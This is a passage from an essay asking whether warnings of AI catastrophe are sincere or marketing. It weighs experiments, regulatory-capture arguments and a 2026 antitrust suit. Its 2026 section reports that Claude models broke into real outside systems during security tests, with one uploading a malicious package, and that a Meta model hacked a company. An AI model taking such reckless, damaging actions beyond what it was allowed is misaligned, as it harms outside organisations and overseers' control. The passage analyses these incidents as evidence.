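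The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe are advertising fits some executives at some companies, but it doesn't fit Hinton, the scientist whose name gave the 2023 statement much of its authority. He began to warn the public after he left his job at Google, as the Associated Press (2025) reported, and Fortune (2026) describes him as still warning of catastrophe and even extinction. If such warnings were simply good marketing, the biggest sellers of AI would presumably use them too, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon.

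According to the newsletter column *Existential Risk*, the linguist Emily Bender thinks doomsaying about AI obscures discrimination, surveillance, polluted information, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

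That is good evidence about the public, but legislators can act on fewer problems than the public can worry about. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to gain wealth and power, and that the regulation AI leaders had proposed would entrench their own wealth and power. For example, an expensive licence to train large models would inconvenience Google but could put a small competitor out of business. This version of the claim is more plausible than the one about headlines, and the experiments don't test it.

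### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

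The incidents are evidence against the view that the danger is wholly unreal. A system that keeps pursuing a goal despite signs that it is doing damage is a small example of what Torres described in 2022. But people had asked the models to hack and had given them false information about where they were, and nothing in the four cases shows a model resisting shutdown or seeking power for itself. Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from these cases.

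The break-ins also make the distraction claim harder to apply, because they were present harms to real organisations and the kind of failure that people who fear catastrophe have predicted. Better isolation of test systems and legal liability for the damage would help with both present harms and the feared catastrophe, so Galbraith's question about who should handle the risk is more useful than a dispute over which risk deserves more attention.

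The incidents are weaker evidence of motive. A cynic could reply that a company confessing that its model is a dangerous hacker is still boasting about it. However, CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and Meta has not built its brand on fear of AI. The advertising theory can explain why Anthropic published a long assessment, but the break-ins still happened.

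The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Critics had said that talk of danger helps the companies sell more AI, but the subscribers allege that it was part of a plan to supply less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

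A lawsuit's allegations don't prove anything about motive, and Amodei could have made his request for quite different reasons. A company that feared AI, but also feared that its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone, would want permission to talk to them. So would a company that wanted less competition. If a company slowed down alone, even though this put it at a real disadvantage, that would be much better evidence of sincerity, but none of the four has stopped building more powerful models.
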